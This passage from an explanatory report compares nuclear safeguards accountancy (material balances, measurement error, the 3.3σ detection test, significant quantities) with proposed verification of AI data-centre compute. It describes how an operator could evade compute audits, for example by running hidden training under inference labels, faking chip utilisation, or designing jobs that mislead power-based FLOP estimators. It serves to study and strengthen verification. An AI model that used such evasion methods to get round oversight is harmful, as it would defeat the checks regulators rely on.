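where σ is a known constant for how readily calcium-40 absorbs a neutron and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. For Φ = 10^21 the ratio is about 0.0004. It does not matter how much calcium the graphite contained to begin with, because more calcium means proportionally more of both kinds of atom. The inspector measures the ratio at several dozen points in the core and uses a computer model of the reactor to convert the result into plutonium.

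Researchers call this the graphite isotope ratio method. *Feasibility of Isotopic Measurements* (Gerlach, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) reports on the laboratory side, drawing on an experiment that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory completed in 1994. Fetter thought that the method could estimate a reactor's lifetime production to within about 10 per cent. The uncertainty matters because inspectors check the estimate against the state's declaration. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Plutonium Production Estimates Using the Isotope Ratio Method*, Jung and Göttsche simulated how different sources of error affect the estimate, using models of a Canadian reactor type and of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon.

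Even a perfect measurement of the graphite could not show whether an operator used spare neutrons to make plutonium or tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. Operators make tritium by placing lithium in the reactor instead of uranium, and the same neutrons reach the graphite either way. Fetter concedes that an inspector can only check that the declared amounts of both products are consistent with the total number of neutrons.

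Both methods work because the service acts on matter that stays behind. Computation leaves no comparable record in a chip. Chips do wear out, but the wear depends on heat and voltage as well as the amount of work, and Baker and colleagues mention it as one of the things that make it harder to estimate computation from power. So if finished computing has an equivalent of tails or graphite, the auditor has to look for it outside the chip.

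### Weights, logs and electricity bills

The weights are the obvious candidate, since they are the product of a training run and an inspector can ask to see them. Their size says something about the computation. For a standard language model that uses all its weights on every token (a token is a word or part of one), engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

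Training compute can be estimated as 6 FLOP per weight per training token, much as the value function in enrichment converts quantities of input and output into an amount of service. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion weights but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10^23. Shavit lists similar totals of 3.14 × 10^23 and 5.76 × 10^23.

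So the smaller file took nearly twice as much computation. An inspector with a weights file can count the weights but not the training tokens, because training changes the weights' values, not their number. This is like having an enrichment plant's product without knowing how much feed went in. Chinchilla's file would still be 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight if it had been trained on ten times as many tokens.

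The values of a model's weights affect how well it performs, and a model that scores far above others of its size has probably had more or better training. But better algorithms and better data also raise scores, so a high score doesn't show how long training lasted. A developer can also start from an older model's weights, or train on another model's answers, so that much of the computation behind a result happened elsewhere. And many jobs leave no weights to examine, including inference, failed experiments and any run whose weights the developer has deleted.

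In Shavit's scheme, chips record fragments of the weights while they work. He states that a fragment is useless to an inspector without the training transcript, meaning the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that produced it. With the transcript, the inspector can test whether that training leads to that fragment. This confirms that a computation took place, but it does not put an upper limit on what the chips did, since they could have done other work between recorded fragments.

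Logs are the counterpart of a reactor's power records and, like them, can be falsified. Fetter noted in 1993 that investigators could check old paper records by the age of the ink and the fibres in the paper, whereas an operator could easily alter computer files without leaving a sign. AI companies have only computer files, so researchers favour securing the evidence while the work is running. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes that devices on the network cables send the inspector a hash of the traffic as it passes. The company keeps the traffic itself, but if it later changes the traffic, the hash will no longer match. Like a seal, a hash does not measure anything and protects a record only from the moment it is applied, so this method cannot check runs that took place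 before the devices were installed.

Electricity looks more promising, because a utility or an independent meter can supply the figures and the operator cannot easily forge them. It resembles the heat record of a reactor. But physics fixes the yield of plutonium per megawatt-day within fairly narrow limits, and it does not fix the number of operations per kilowatt-hour. Baker and colleagues write the estimate as

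operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

where P(t) is the chips' power draw at time t and E(t) is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. The meter supplies P. Finding E is the difficulty, because it depends on the type of arithmetic, the traffic between the processor and its memory, the clock speed and the cooling. Baker and colleagues put the share of peak speed that chips achieve at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A given power reading may therefore fit a whole menu of jobs with different numbers of operations.

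They show how an operator could exploit this with two servers, using simplified figures. In a given time, the first server can perform 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can perform 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator tells the auditor that each server did the job it is slow at, for a total of 200 operations. In fact each did the job it is fast at, for a total of 400, so the operator can produce the 200 declared results and has another 200 operations to spare. Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring operators to account for the hardware as if they had assigned the jobs sensibly.

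The meter is much better at showing whether a server was busy, idle or switched off at a particular time, and an auditor can build a balance on that information.

### A balance that closes

Proposals for compute accounting differ in what they add up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer might prove that it had trained no model above a FLOP threshold. The developer would have all its workloads verified without disclosing them, and show that none was part of such a run and that their FLOP add up to the total capacity of its data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the sum can be in operations or hours.

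The choice of unit matters a great deal. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each have a theoretical capacity of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If they spend almost all that time on declared jobs at 40 per cent of peak, the declared work comes to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. More than 60 per cent of the capacity is then unexplained, even though nobody has hidden anything, because chips routinely spend time waiting for data.

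Counting in hours avoids this, because an hour passes whether the chip is working hard or not. Hotels have the same arithmetic. A hotel with 200 rooms has 6,000 room-nights to sell in a 30-day month, and each of them was either let, empty or out of service. An auditor who knows the number of rooms can check the total without asking what the guests did. For chips the equation is

capacity = declared work + idle time + repair time + unexplained chip-time

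Capacity is the total chip-time of the area. If 2,000 more chips arrive at the end of day 30 of a 90-day period, they add 2,000 × 60 × 24, or 2.88 million chip-hours. Unlike computation, capacity has a physical inventory, because an inspector who doubts the number of chips can count them again. Baker and colleagues consider chip-hours fairly easy to measure, since several physical signs go with them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses the hours a cloud provider has billed to check an estimate of the FLOP the provider supplied.

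A data centre with 100,000 chips has 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day period. Suppose that its operator declares the following:

| Entry | Million chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main training run of a new model) | 120 | 55.6% |
| Inference | 60 | 27.8% |
| Experiments | 20 | 9.3% |
| Idle or in repair | 14 | 6.5% |
| Unexplained | 2 | 0.9% |
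| Capacity | 216 | 100% |

The unexplained entry is what remains when the auditor subtracts the others from capacity: 216 − 120 − 60 − 20 − 14 = 2. To see what an operator could have done with it, the auditor converts it into operations. Two million chip-hours are 7.2 billion chip-seconds, and at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip (the H100 at 40 per cent of its peak) they come to

7.2 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

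The conversion depends on the speed that the auditor assumes, so the figure in FLOP is less certain than the figure in hours. The missing chip-time would be enough to train PaLM, Google's largest language model of 2022, which took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP according to Shavit. It equals about 930 chips working throughout the 90 days, or all 100,000 chips working for 20 hours. The balance cannot distinguish between these cases, which matters to an auditor because a small, steady loss of hours looks like poor record-keeping, while a single block of 20 hours does not.

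Unexplained chip-time is the closest equivalent to MUF in computing, but it can't be physically recovered. If 0.8 kg of plutonium is missing, staff may find some of it when they clean out a duct the following spring. An auditor with two million unexplained chip-hours from last quarter can only look for better records of what the chips were doing. The next quarter's balance starts from a new count of chips, with no trace of the old discrepancy.

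An operator could also make the balance close by entering whatever hours are left over as experiments, as with the waste figure in the pellet area. The experiments entry would then come to 22 million chip-hours. Hiding hours as idle or repair time is especially tempting because neither is expected to produce output. Power meters on each server help check idle time, since a chip in the middle of a training run draws far more power than an idle one. To check repair time, the auditor could compare the operator's entries with maintenance records and look for the removed servers on the repair bench.

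### Work under the wrong label

Suppose that all these checks succeed. The auditor has counted the chips, the meters confirm that 14 million chip-hours were idle or in repair, and the operator has a job record for each of the 200 million declared chip-hours. For more than 92 per cent of the capacity, the auditor knows that the chips were busy but still relies on the operator's labels for what they were computing.

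An operator who wanted to train a forbidden model would have no reason to leave the time unexplained, because it could train during 12 million of the 60 million hours it reported as inference. The unexplained entry would stay at 2 million hours, every total would agree, and the hidden run would get about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, six times what the unexplained time could have supplied. The tritium problem is similar, because the neutrons add up but the inspector does not know what the operator made with them.

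Nuclear inspectors can usually check a false declaration against physical evidence. If an operator declares reactor fuel that was never made, inspectors can look for it, and producing weapon-grade uranium changes the tails. By contrast, an auditor of computing has to distinguish training from inference while the work is under way. Large training runs link thousands of chips that constantly exchange gradients, whereas inference runs efficiently on groups of a few dozen to a few hundred chips, with little traffic between groups. Power use also differs, because chips spend much of their time during inference waiting for memory.

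An operator can disguise these signs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that an operator could fake how hard its chips are working for a moderate penalty, such as a 20 per cent rise in cost. In the case above, 12 million chip-hours would then do the work of 10 million, and the hidden run would still reach 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues add that an operator might free some chip-time for other work by compressing a declared job into fewer hours while its power pattern still looked right.

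A physical restriction may be more reliable than a label. If the operator agrees to slow the links between groups of inference chips, those chips cannot take part in a large training run, even if the records are incomplete. In the example, this could rule out large training runs during all 60 million inference hours and let the auditor concentrate on the 20 million hours of experiments. However, developers are getting better at training over slow links, so the restriction would become less effective each year. It also would not prevent small training runs that fit inside one group.

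The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training then strengthens what worked. Generating the attempts is physically inference but is part of training, so an agreement would have to state how to count it. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific simulations. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether it is training a neural network or doing something unrelated, and he concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from his scheme until such a method existed. An operator could move the simulations to ordinary processors or let the auditor see their code where it is not sensitive, which Baker and colleagues include among their options.

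Mislabelling can also happen inside a declaration that is otherwise true. Suppose that the operator did carry out the declared pre-training run, of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but did it at 50 per cent of peak speed and not the 40 per cent it claims. The run then took 96 million chip-hours. The other 24 million were free for hidden work, which at the higher speed amounts to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor should credit a declared job only with the time an efficient operator would have needed:

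chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × achievable share of peak)

At 50 per cent efficiency, which they say training runs commonly reach, the declared run accounts for 96 million chip-hours, and the missing 24 million move into the unexplained entry. If an honest operator's cluster really runs at 40 per cent, its unexplained time also rises, from 2 million to 26 million chip-hours, only because its software is slow. Baker and colleagues would help such operators improve their efficiency, perhaps in return for payment, but they acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a rival.

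Even a perfect division of chip-time between training and inference would not be enough to check compliance with some rules. Cankaya argues that the total FLOP of a training run, or the split between training and inference, gives little information about compliance with the rules that governments are likely to want. The hardest violation he considers is an owner's use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The operator would truthfully declare inference on that model, so every entry in the balance would be correct, and an inspector could find the violation only by examining individual jobs.

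## Measurement error and the smallest diversion a balance can reveal

Accounts rarely balance exactly, even when the operator is honest. The pellet area ended its year 0.8 kg of plutonium short, and the AI data centre had 2 million chip-hours that its operator could not explain. To judge whether such a gap matters, an inspector needs to know how large a gap measurement error alone would produce. For nuclear material that quantity is σMUF. It also determines the smallest theft that a balance can reveal, which in the largest plants is many times the amount needed for a bomb.

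### Random and systematic error

The IAEA attributes measurement errors to causes such as unrepresentative samples, instrument calibration, background radiation and the limited time a detector spends counting. It excludes mistakes, such as a mistyped weight, from its error estimates.

Random error varies from one measurement to the next, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average of many measurements comes close to the true value. Systematic error stays the same throughout a series. A scale that reads 0.3 per cent too high all morning overstates the weight of every drum by that proportion, and weighing a drum again repeats the error.

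Suppose the pellet area received its 300 kg of plutonium in 100 cans of 3 kg each, and the random error in weighing one can has a standard deviation of 60 g. Some cans read high and others low, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of cans, to √100 × 60 g = 600 g. The scale may also be off by an unknown constant amount. Staff who have worked with such scales put the standard deviation of this systematic error at 8 g per can. It is the same for every can, so the error in the total is 100 × 8 g = 800 g. The systematic error is much smaller than the random error for a single can, but larger over the year.

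Independent errors combine by adding their squares. With n cans, a random error r per can and a systematic error s per can, the uncertainty of the receipts is

σX = √(n·r² + n²·s²) = √(600² + 800²) = 1,000 g

Weighing each can several times reduces only the random part:

| Weighings per can | Random error in total | Systematic error in total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 g | 800 g | 1,000 g |
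| 4 | 300 g | 800 g | 854 g |
| 100 | 60 g | 800 g | 802 g |

The total is barely a fifth more precise after ten thousand weighings than after one hundred. To get below 800 g, staff have to reduce the systematic error. They can weigh a reference object of certified mass and correct for the difference, which leaves a smaller error because neither the reference nor the comparison is perfect. Or they can divide the cans among four scales whose errors are unrelated, which halves the systematic error to 400 g.

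### Combining the errors into σMUF

The balance has four terms, MUF = PB + X − Y − PE, and each has its own uncertainty. The errors in Y and PE do not reduce the uncertainty of the result just because the equation subtracts those terms, since nobody knows whether a given error is positive or negative. If the four errors are independent, their squares add:

σMUF = √(σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²)

Specialists call this calculation error propagation. For the pellet area, take 0.5 kg as the uncertainty of each physical inventory, 1.0 kg for receipts and 0.9 kg for shipments and waste together:

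σMUF = √(0.5² + 1.0² + 0.9² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.5 kg

The MUF of 0.8 kg is therefore about half a standard deviation. An honest operator with these instruments would see a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 60 per cent of years.

The largest errors account for most of the sum. If staff could measure both inventories perfectly, σMUF would fall only from 1.5 to about 1.35 kg, so an operator who can afford only one better instrument should use it to measure the flows.

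The formula needs extra terms if the four errors are related. Related errors can help the operator because they can partly cancel in MUF. If staff weighed everything on one scale that read 0.3 per cent too high, all four terms would be 0.3 per cent too high, but MUF would be 0.802 kg instead of 0.8 kg. Reprocessing plants get little of this benefit because their plutonium arrives in used fuel, which they dissolve and measure as a radioactive liquid, and leaves as a purified product, which they measure by other methods.

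### What inspectors expect of a plant

In the 1970s the IAEA used operating experience to set the uncertainty that each type of plant should achieve when it closes a balance. The figures are relative standard deviations. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, an inspector multiplies them by the plant's throughput, the quantity of material it has handled over the period:

| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty | σMUF for each tonne |
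|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 2 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 3 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 5 kg |
| Reprocessing (uranium) | 0.8% | 8 kg |
| Reprocessing (plutonium) | 1% | 10 kg |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 40 kg |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 250 kg |

The pellet area handled 300 kg and achieved a σMUF of 1.5 kg, which is what the standard for plutonium fuel fabrication allows for that amount. The 2022 edition of the glossary still has the same seven figures.

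An operator who plans to steal material benefits from a large σMUF, because more of the theft will pass as measurement error. The agency therefore checks the operator's estimate of σMUF. Inspectors watch staff calibrate their instruments, give the staff samples of known composition to measure, and send other samples for analysis. The agency also uses years of paired results, in which the operator and an inspector measured the same item, to calculate the size of each side's random and systematic errors. An auditor of AI compute could similarly ask the operator to run reference jobs whose number of operations both of them know.

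### The 3.3σ test

If no material is missing and the measurements have no hidden bias, MUF follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σMUF. An inspector chooses a threshold and investigates any MUF above it. Lowering the threshold catches more thefts but leads to more investigations of honest operators. With a threshold of 1.645σMUF, the inspector will investigate 5 per cent of balances in which nothing is missing.

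Now let an operator remove a quantity L and keep true records. The curve has the same width but its centre moves from zero to L. For 95 per cent of the possible results to lie above the threshold, L has to exceed it by another 1.645σMUF:

L = 1.645σMUF + 1.645σMUF = 3.29σMUF ≈ 3.3σMUF

For the pellet area, the threshold is about 2.5 kg and the detectable loss is about 4.9 kg. This loss is less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium, so the test is good enough for a plant of this size.

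A loss of less than 3.3σMUF is not invisible. It is just less likely to raise an alarm:

| Loss | Chance of an alarm, 5% false alarm rate | Chance of an alarm, 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 1σMUF | 26% | 9% |
| 2σMUF | 64% | 37% |
| 3.3σMUF | 95% | 83% |
| 4σMUF | 99% | 95% |

The operator in Section 2 who took 2 kg and blamed measurement error declared an MUF of 2.8 kg. An inspector would investigate at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, where the threshold is 2.5 kg, but not at 1 per cent, where it is 3.5 kg. The operator was unlucky that measurement error added 0.8 kg to the gap. Averaged over all possible errors, a theft of 2 kg from this area would raise an alarm about 38 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent rate.

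The 5 per cent false alarm rate comes from the agency's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which recommended it in the 1970s together with a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent. The glossary now gives 1 per cent as a typical false alarm rate. At that rate, the loss has to reach about 4σMUF for a 95 per cent chance of detection, so the 3.3σ rule is more favourable to the inspector.

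The rule also assumes that the operator's records are true. To check for false records, inspectors compare their own measurements with the declared ones. They apply the same kind of test to the difference, but its standard deviation includes the inspectors' measurement errors as well as the operator's.

### A plant that handles eight tonnes a year

The expected uncertainty grows with the amount of material a plant processes, while the amount needed for a bomb is fixed. A commercial reprocessing plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and take one physical inventory a year. At 1 per cent uncertainty, σMUF is 80 kg and the detectable loss is 3.3 × 80 kg, or about 260 kg, which is roughly 33 significant quantities.

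Detection is even less likely if the operator takes only one significant quantity, because 8 kg is a tenth of σMUF. The chance of an alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the operators of a hundred such plants each took 8 kg in a year, inspectors would expect about six alarms, compared with five if none took any.

To detect 8 kg with 95 per cent probability, σMUF would have to be 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of throughput. Nobody expects a reprocessing plant to measure that well. Closing the balance more often also lowers σMUF, because less material passes through in each period. If σMUF is 1 per cent of throughput, the test can detect 8 kg as long as no more than about 240 kg has passed through, which takes 11 days in this plant. A full inventory involves removing material from the process equipment to measure it, so an operator who did this every 11 days would have little time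 left to reprocess fuel.

Monthly balances are a compromise. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so σMUF is 6.7 kg and the detectable loss is 22 kg, a little under three significant quantities. This works against an operator who takes everything in a single month. An operator who takes a twelfth each month would stay below the monthly threshold, and inspectors would have to add the twelve results together. How much the addition helps depends on the kind of error:

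- If all the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the year is √12 × 6.7, or 23 kg. The detectable loss is then about 76 kg.
- If they are all systematic, they add up in full to 80 kg, and the detectable loss is 260 kg again.

In a real plant the answer will lie between the two. Frequent balances also produce more false alarms. A plant with no diversion that closes twelve independent balances a year, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians have designed sequential tests for this situation, and the IAEA's deadlines for detecting a diversion are the main reason to use them.

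### Marvin Miller's criticism and the replies

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument about a real plant, in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, also an advocacy group, restates Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) and asks whether it still held.

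Miller considered the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. He calculated that, with an uncertainty of 1 per cent and one inventory a year, the plant would have to lose 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a diversion had occurred. The figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. He also pointed out that some plutonium ends up where instruments measure it badly, such as in the pieces of metal tubing left when a plant dissolves used fuel, and that the resulting errors can build up from one year to the next.

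The IAEA had already accepted the arithmetic. According to Lyman, the agency acknowledged that it could not meet its goal of one significant quantity in such plants and used a relaxed standard, the accountancy verification goal. This came from a formula for the smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect:

E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative uncertainty of the plant's measurements, and A is the plant's throughput between inventories. The formula is the 3.3σ rule with δ × A substituted for σMUF.

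The dispute was mainly about what to conclude from the calculation. Miller thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as criteria for judging whether safeguards work, and by that standard safeguards on large plants fail. A defender can answer that one significant quantity is a target for planning inspections, and that nobody promised to reach it by accountancy alone. INFCIRC/153 combines accountancy with containment and surveillance. If walls, seals and cameras cover every route out of the building, an operator cannot use the full 260 kg of uncertainty, because it cannot get the plutonium out. This is a fair reply, but it means that the assurance comes mainly from the cameras and seals, and the balance could not make up for a route they had missed.

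Another reply is that technology has improved. In 2001 officials of BNFL, the British state-owned nuclear company, and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, reported that near-real-time accountancy, in which operators draw up frequent balances while the plant runs, was fully operational at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England. Lyman calls the claim a bluff because a large leak at Thorp later went unnoticed for months. He also cites measurements of heavily contaminated plutonium scrap in Japan that were uncertain by 10 to 50 per cent, against the international standard of 4 per cent. At 10 per cent uncertainty, a store holding 150 kg of plutonium in scrap has a σ of 15 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is 49 kg, or six significant quantities.

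Better instruments could also reduce a plant's measurement error without solving the problem. If the operator of the 8-tonne plant halved its uncertainty to 0.5 per cent, the smallest detectable loss would still be about 130 kg.

The agency dropped the accountancy verification goal. Lyman did not find it in the revised criteria of 1991 or in the 2001 glossary. Some people described this as an attempt to tighten standards, but he suspects that it also hid an embarrassing figure. Dropping the goal did not change the accuracy of any plant's measurements, so the 3.3σ calculation still applies.

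Lyman would also accept more false alarms. He argues that people put up with many unnecessary airport searches after the attacks of September 2001, and that inspectors should likewise be willing to investigate more honest operators to catch a theft. This would achieve little on its own. With a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.84σMUF and the detectable loss to about 2.5σMUF. In the 8-tonne plant that is still 200 kg, and inspectors would wrongly suspect the operator about one year in five.

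Engineers have proposed better measurement and more frequent inspection many times. A press release from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas (NPPP, 2016) gives three reasons why these proposals have not been adopted: the nuclear industry opposes intrusive inspections, governments worry about sovereignty, and the improvements cost money. All three would apply to AI companies and the governments that host them.

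### The same test on a data centre

The data centre in Section 3 had 100,000 H100 chips and an accounting period of 90 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, its 216 million chip-hours would produce about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If an auditor could measure the operations performed, from power meters or other instruments, the counterpart of MUF would be

excess = measured FLOP − declared FLOP

A hidden training run would make the excess positive. Measurement error would make it vary around zero if the operator was honest, with a standard deviation σ, and the 3.3σ rule gives the amount of hidden work that the auditor could detect:

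| σ as a share of the total | σ in FLOP | Detectable hidden work | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10^24 FLOP | 330 chips for 90 days |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 chips for 90 days |
| 10% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 chips for 90 days |

With σ at 1 per cent, the auditor could just detect a run of 10^25 FLOP, a size at which some rules begin to apply. With σ at 10 per cent, the operator could devote almost a third of the data centre's compute to hidden work and still have a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If the operator diverted half that amount, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the chance of passing would be about even.

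The large-plant problem is likely to be worse for AI, because data centres are growing. If a data centre's output doubled every six months, as the compute used in training has done, it would be 16 times as large after two years. With a σ of 1 per cent, the smallest diversion an auditor could detect would then be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Detecting a diversion of 10^25 FLOP would require a σ of about 0.06 per cent.

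### How well outside signals measure FLOP

In 2026 a researcher tested how accurate such a measurement would be, using two Nvidia V100 chips joined by fast links. The V100 is several generations old, but developers once used it for leading AI systems. The researcher took the part of an auditor who could read the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was, and how much data passed between them, but could not see the code they were running.

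To get jobs with a known FLOP count, the researcher wrote a program that imitates the training of a language model on random text, and ran it ten times at each of 88 settings. The settings varied features such as the number of layers in the model and the length of the texts. Separate software counted the operations in each job. The researcher fitted an estimator, a formula that converts the signals into a FLOP count, to two-thirds of the settings, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random divisions of the data.

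The researcher began with a formula that combined all three signals, which had a median error of 15.1 per cent. Using power alone lowered it to 12.9 per cent. A small neural network with access to all the signals had the best result, 10.4 per cent.

These medians are not standard deviations, so they cannot go straight into the 3.3σ rule. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, half of them lie within 0.674σ of the true value, and therefore

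σ ≈ median error / 0.674 ≈ 1.48 × median error

For the data centre, the three estimators would give the following:

| Estimator | Median error | σ | Detectable hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three signals, simple formula | 15.1% | 22% | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Power only | 12.9% | 19% | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Small neural network | 10.4% | 15% | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

Even the best estimator would reliably detect a hidden run only if it took up about half of what the data centre could do.

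Averaging power readings from 100,000 chips in a large data centre would reduce random error, but much of the error here comes from the type of job, since one model design uses more energy per operation than another. In a large training run every chip works on the same design, so every estimate will be off in the same direction, like cans all weighed on one faulty scale. Having more jobs of different types reduces this error. If the data centre's 120 million hours of pre-training, 60 million of inference and 20 million of experiments count as three jobs with unrelated errors, the best estimator's σ for the total falls from 15 to about 10 per cent, and the smallest detectable diversion is then 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 1 per cent would take about 240 unrelated jobs of equal size.

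All these figures apply only when the operator is not trying to mislead the estimator. When the researcher designed jobs to mislead it, the most effective approach raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent below the true number of operations. Converting 25 per cent in the same way gives a σ of 37 per cent and a detectable loss larger than the data centre's whole output. If anything, this conversion makes the method look better than it is, because it treats the errors as random when the operator is causing them deliberately. In the worst case, a data centre that performed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would appear to have performed 1.8 × 10^26. An operator who declared the lower figure would have an excess of zero while leaving about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP undeclared.

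Nuclear operators can also exploit weak measurements, but they cannot make a drum of plutonium weigh 41 per cent less by choosing how to use it. A compute operator can change how much energy a chip uses per operation by choosing which job it runs.

The experiment used only two old chips, so it cannot establish how well the method would work in practice. Newer chips divide their energy differently between calculation and moving data, and a cluster of thousands adds network equipment, cooling and broken parts, which the experiment did not include. The jobs only imitated training, and the researcher kept those that used both chips heavily, so the results do not cover inference or a cluster that is often half idle. The readings came from sensors inside the chips, which an inspector could not trust if the operator controlled the software that reports them. One person designed both the estimator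 and the jobs meant to defeat it. A separate team might have found worse weaknesses, or the estimator's designer might have fixed some of those found.

The error might also shrink if engineers calibrated an estimator for a single type of chip and the few model designs a developer actually uses. An auditor could ask for the design of a declared job and predict its power use directly. Baker and colleagues list such predictions among the open research problems. The predictions would use a job and a description of the cluster to estimate the best speed the chips could reach and the power pattern they would produce.

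### Counting hours or measuring operations

Chip-time avoids this difficulty because an auditor can count chips one by one, as inspectors count fuel assemblies, and read the hours from a clock. If each of the 100,000 chips changes jobs ten times in the 90 days, and the records are wrong by a minute at each change, always in the same direction, the total error is a million chip-minutes. That is about 17,000 chip-hours, or 0.008 per cent of capacity. With this error as σ, the detectable gap is about 55,000 chip-hours, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. This is less than a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP detectable with a σ of 1 per cent in measured operations.

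This precision covers only how long the chips were busy. In Section 3, one operator finished its declared pre-training run faster than it claimed and used 24 million of the 120 million declared hours for hidden work. The chip-time balance still closed exactly, and more accurate clocks would not have changed that.

An auditor who measured FLOP might catch this operator. The chips performed about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP over those 120 million hours, but the operator declared 1.7 × 10^26, so the excess is 25 per cent of the declared figure. The best estimator has a σ of 15.4 per cent, which puts the alarm threshold at 1.645 × 15.4, also about 25 per cent. The auditor would therefore notice the hidden work about half the time, provided that the operator had not designed the job to mislead the estimator. Measuring FLOP would not help either against an operator who labels a forbidden run as inference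 and performs the number of operations it declares.

An auditor would get the most from the two methods by using chip-time to establish that no hours are missing from the account, and FLOP estimates for each job to check whether the work declared for those hours is plausible. Testing each job separately also avoids comparing a suspicious run with the error of the whole data centre. The excess of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP was 25 per cent of the pre-training job but only about 15 per cent of all the work the operator declared.

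Security features inside the chips might eventually replace these outside estimates. Baker and colleagues expect that such features could give the smallest margins of error of any method they considered, because inspectors would not have to infer a chip's work from a power meter if the chip reliably logged its own activity. They also warn that these features have unsolved technical problems, that inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer, and that operators might need to replace chips that are not secure enough.

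## Choosing how much unexplained compute matters

An inspector may know that a balance can reveal a hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP and still not know whether smaller runs matter. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses the significant quantity (SQ) to define how much matters. Nobody has chosen a comparable amount of compute. The nearest candidates are the thresholds in AI laws, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

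### How the IAEA uses the significant quantity

An SQ is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which nobody can rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA uses these values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
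| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The first three are direct-use materials, which a state can put into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. The figure for highly enriched uranium counts only the uranium-235, and 25 kg of that is contained in about 28 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment or 125 kg at 20 per cent.

The IAEA warns against confusing a significant quantity (SQ) with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. A critical mass depends on the metal's shape, density and surroundings. A bare sphere needs about 10 kg of plutonium-239 or about 50 kg of uranium-235, but a weapon needs less because it compresses its core and reflects neutrons back into it. An SQ also allows for the material a state would lose while converting it to metal and machining the parts.

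The SQ sets the inspection goal for each plant. Inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more during a balance period, and that the plant did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material. The goal also covers sudden removals, and this part depends on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

The size of the SQ also determines how much work inspectors do. Suppose a store holds 400 sealed cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. An operator who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors have to test 211 cans at random. If the SQ were 1 kg, the operator would have to empty only one can, and inspectors would have to test 380.

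### The argument that 8 kg is too much

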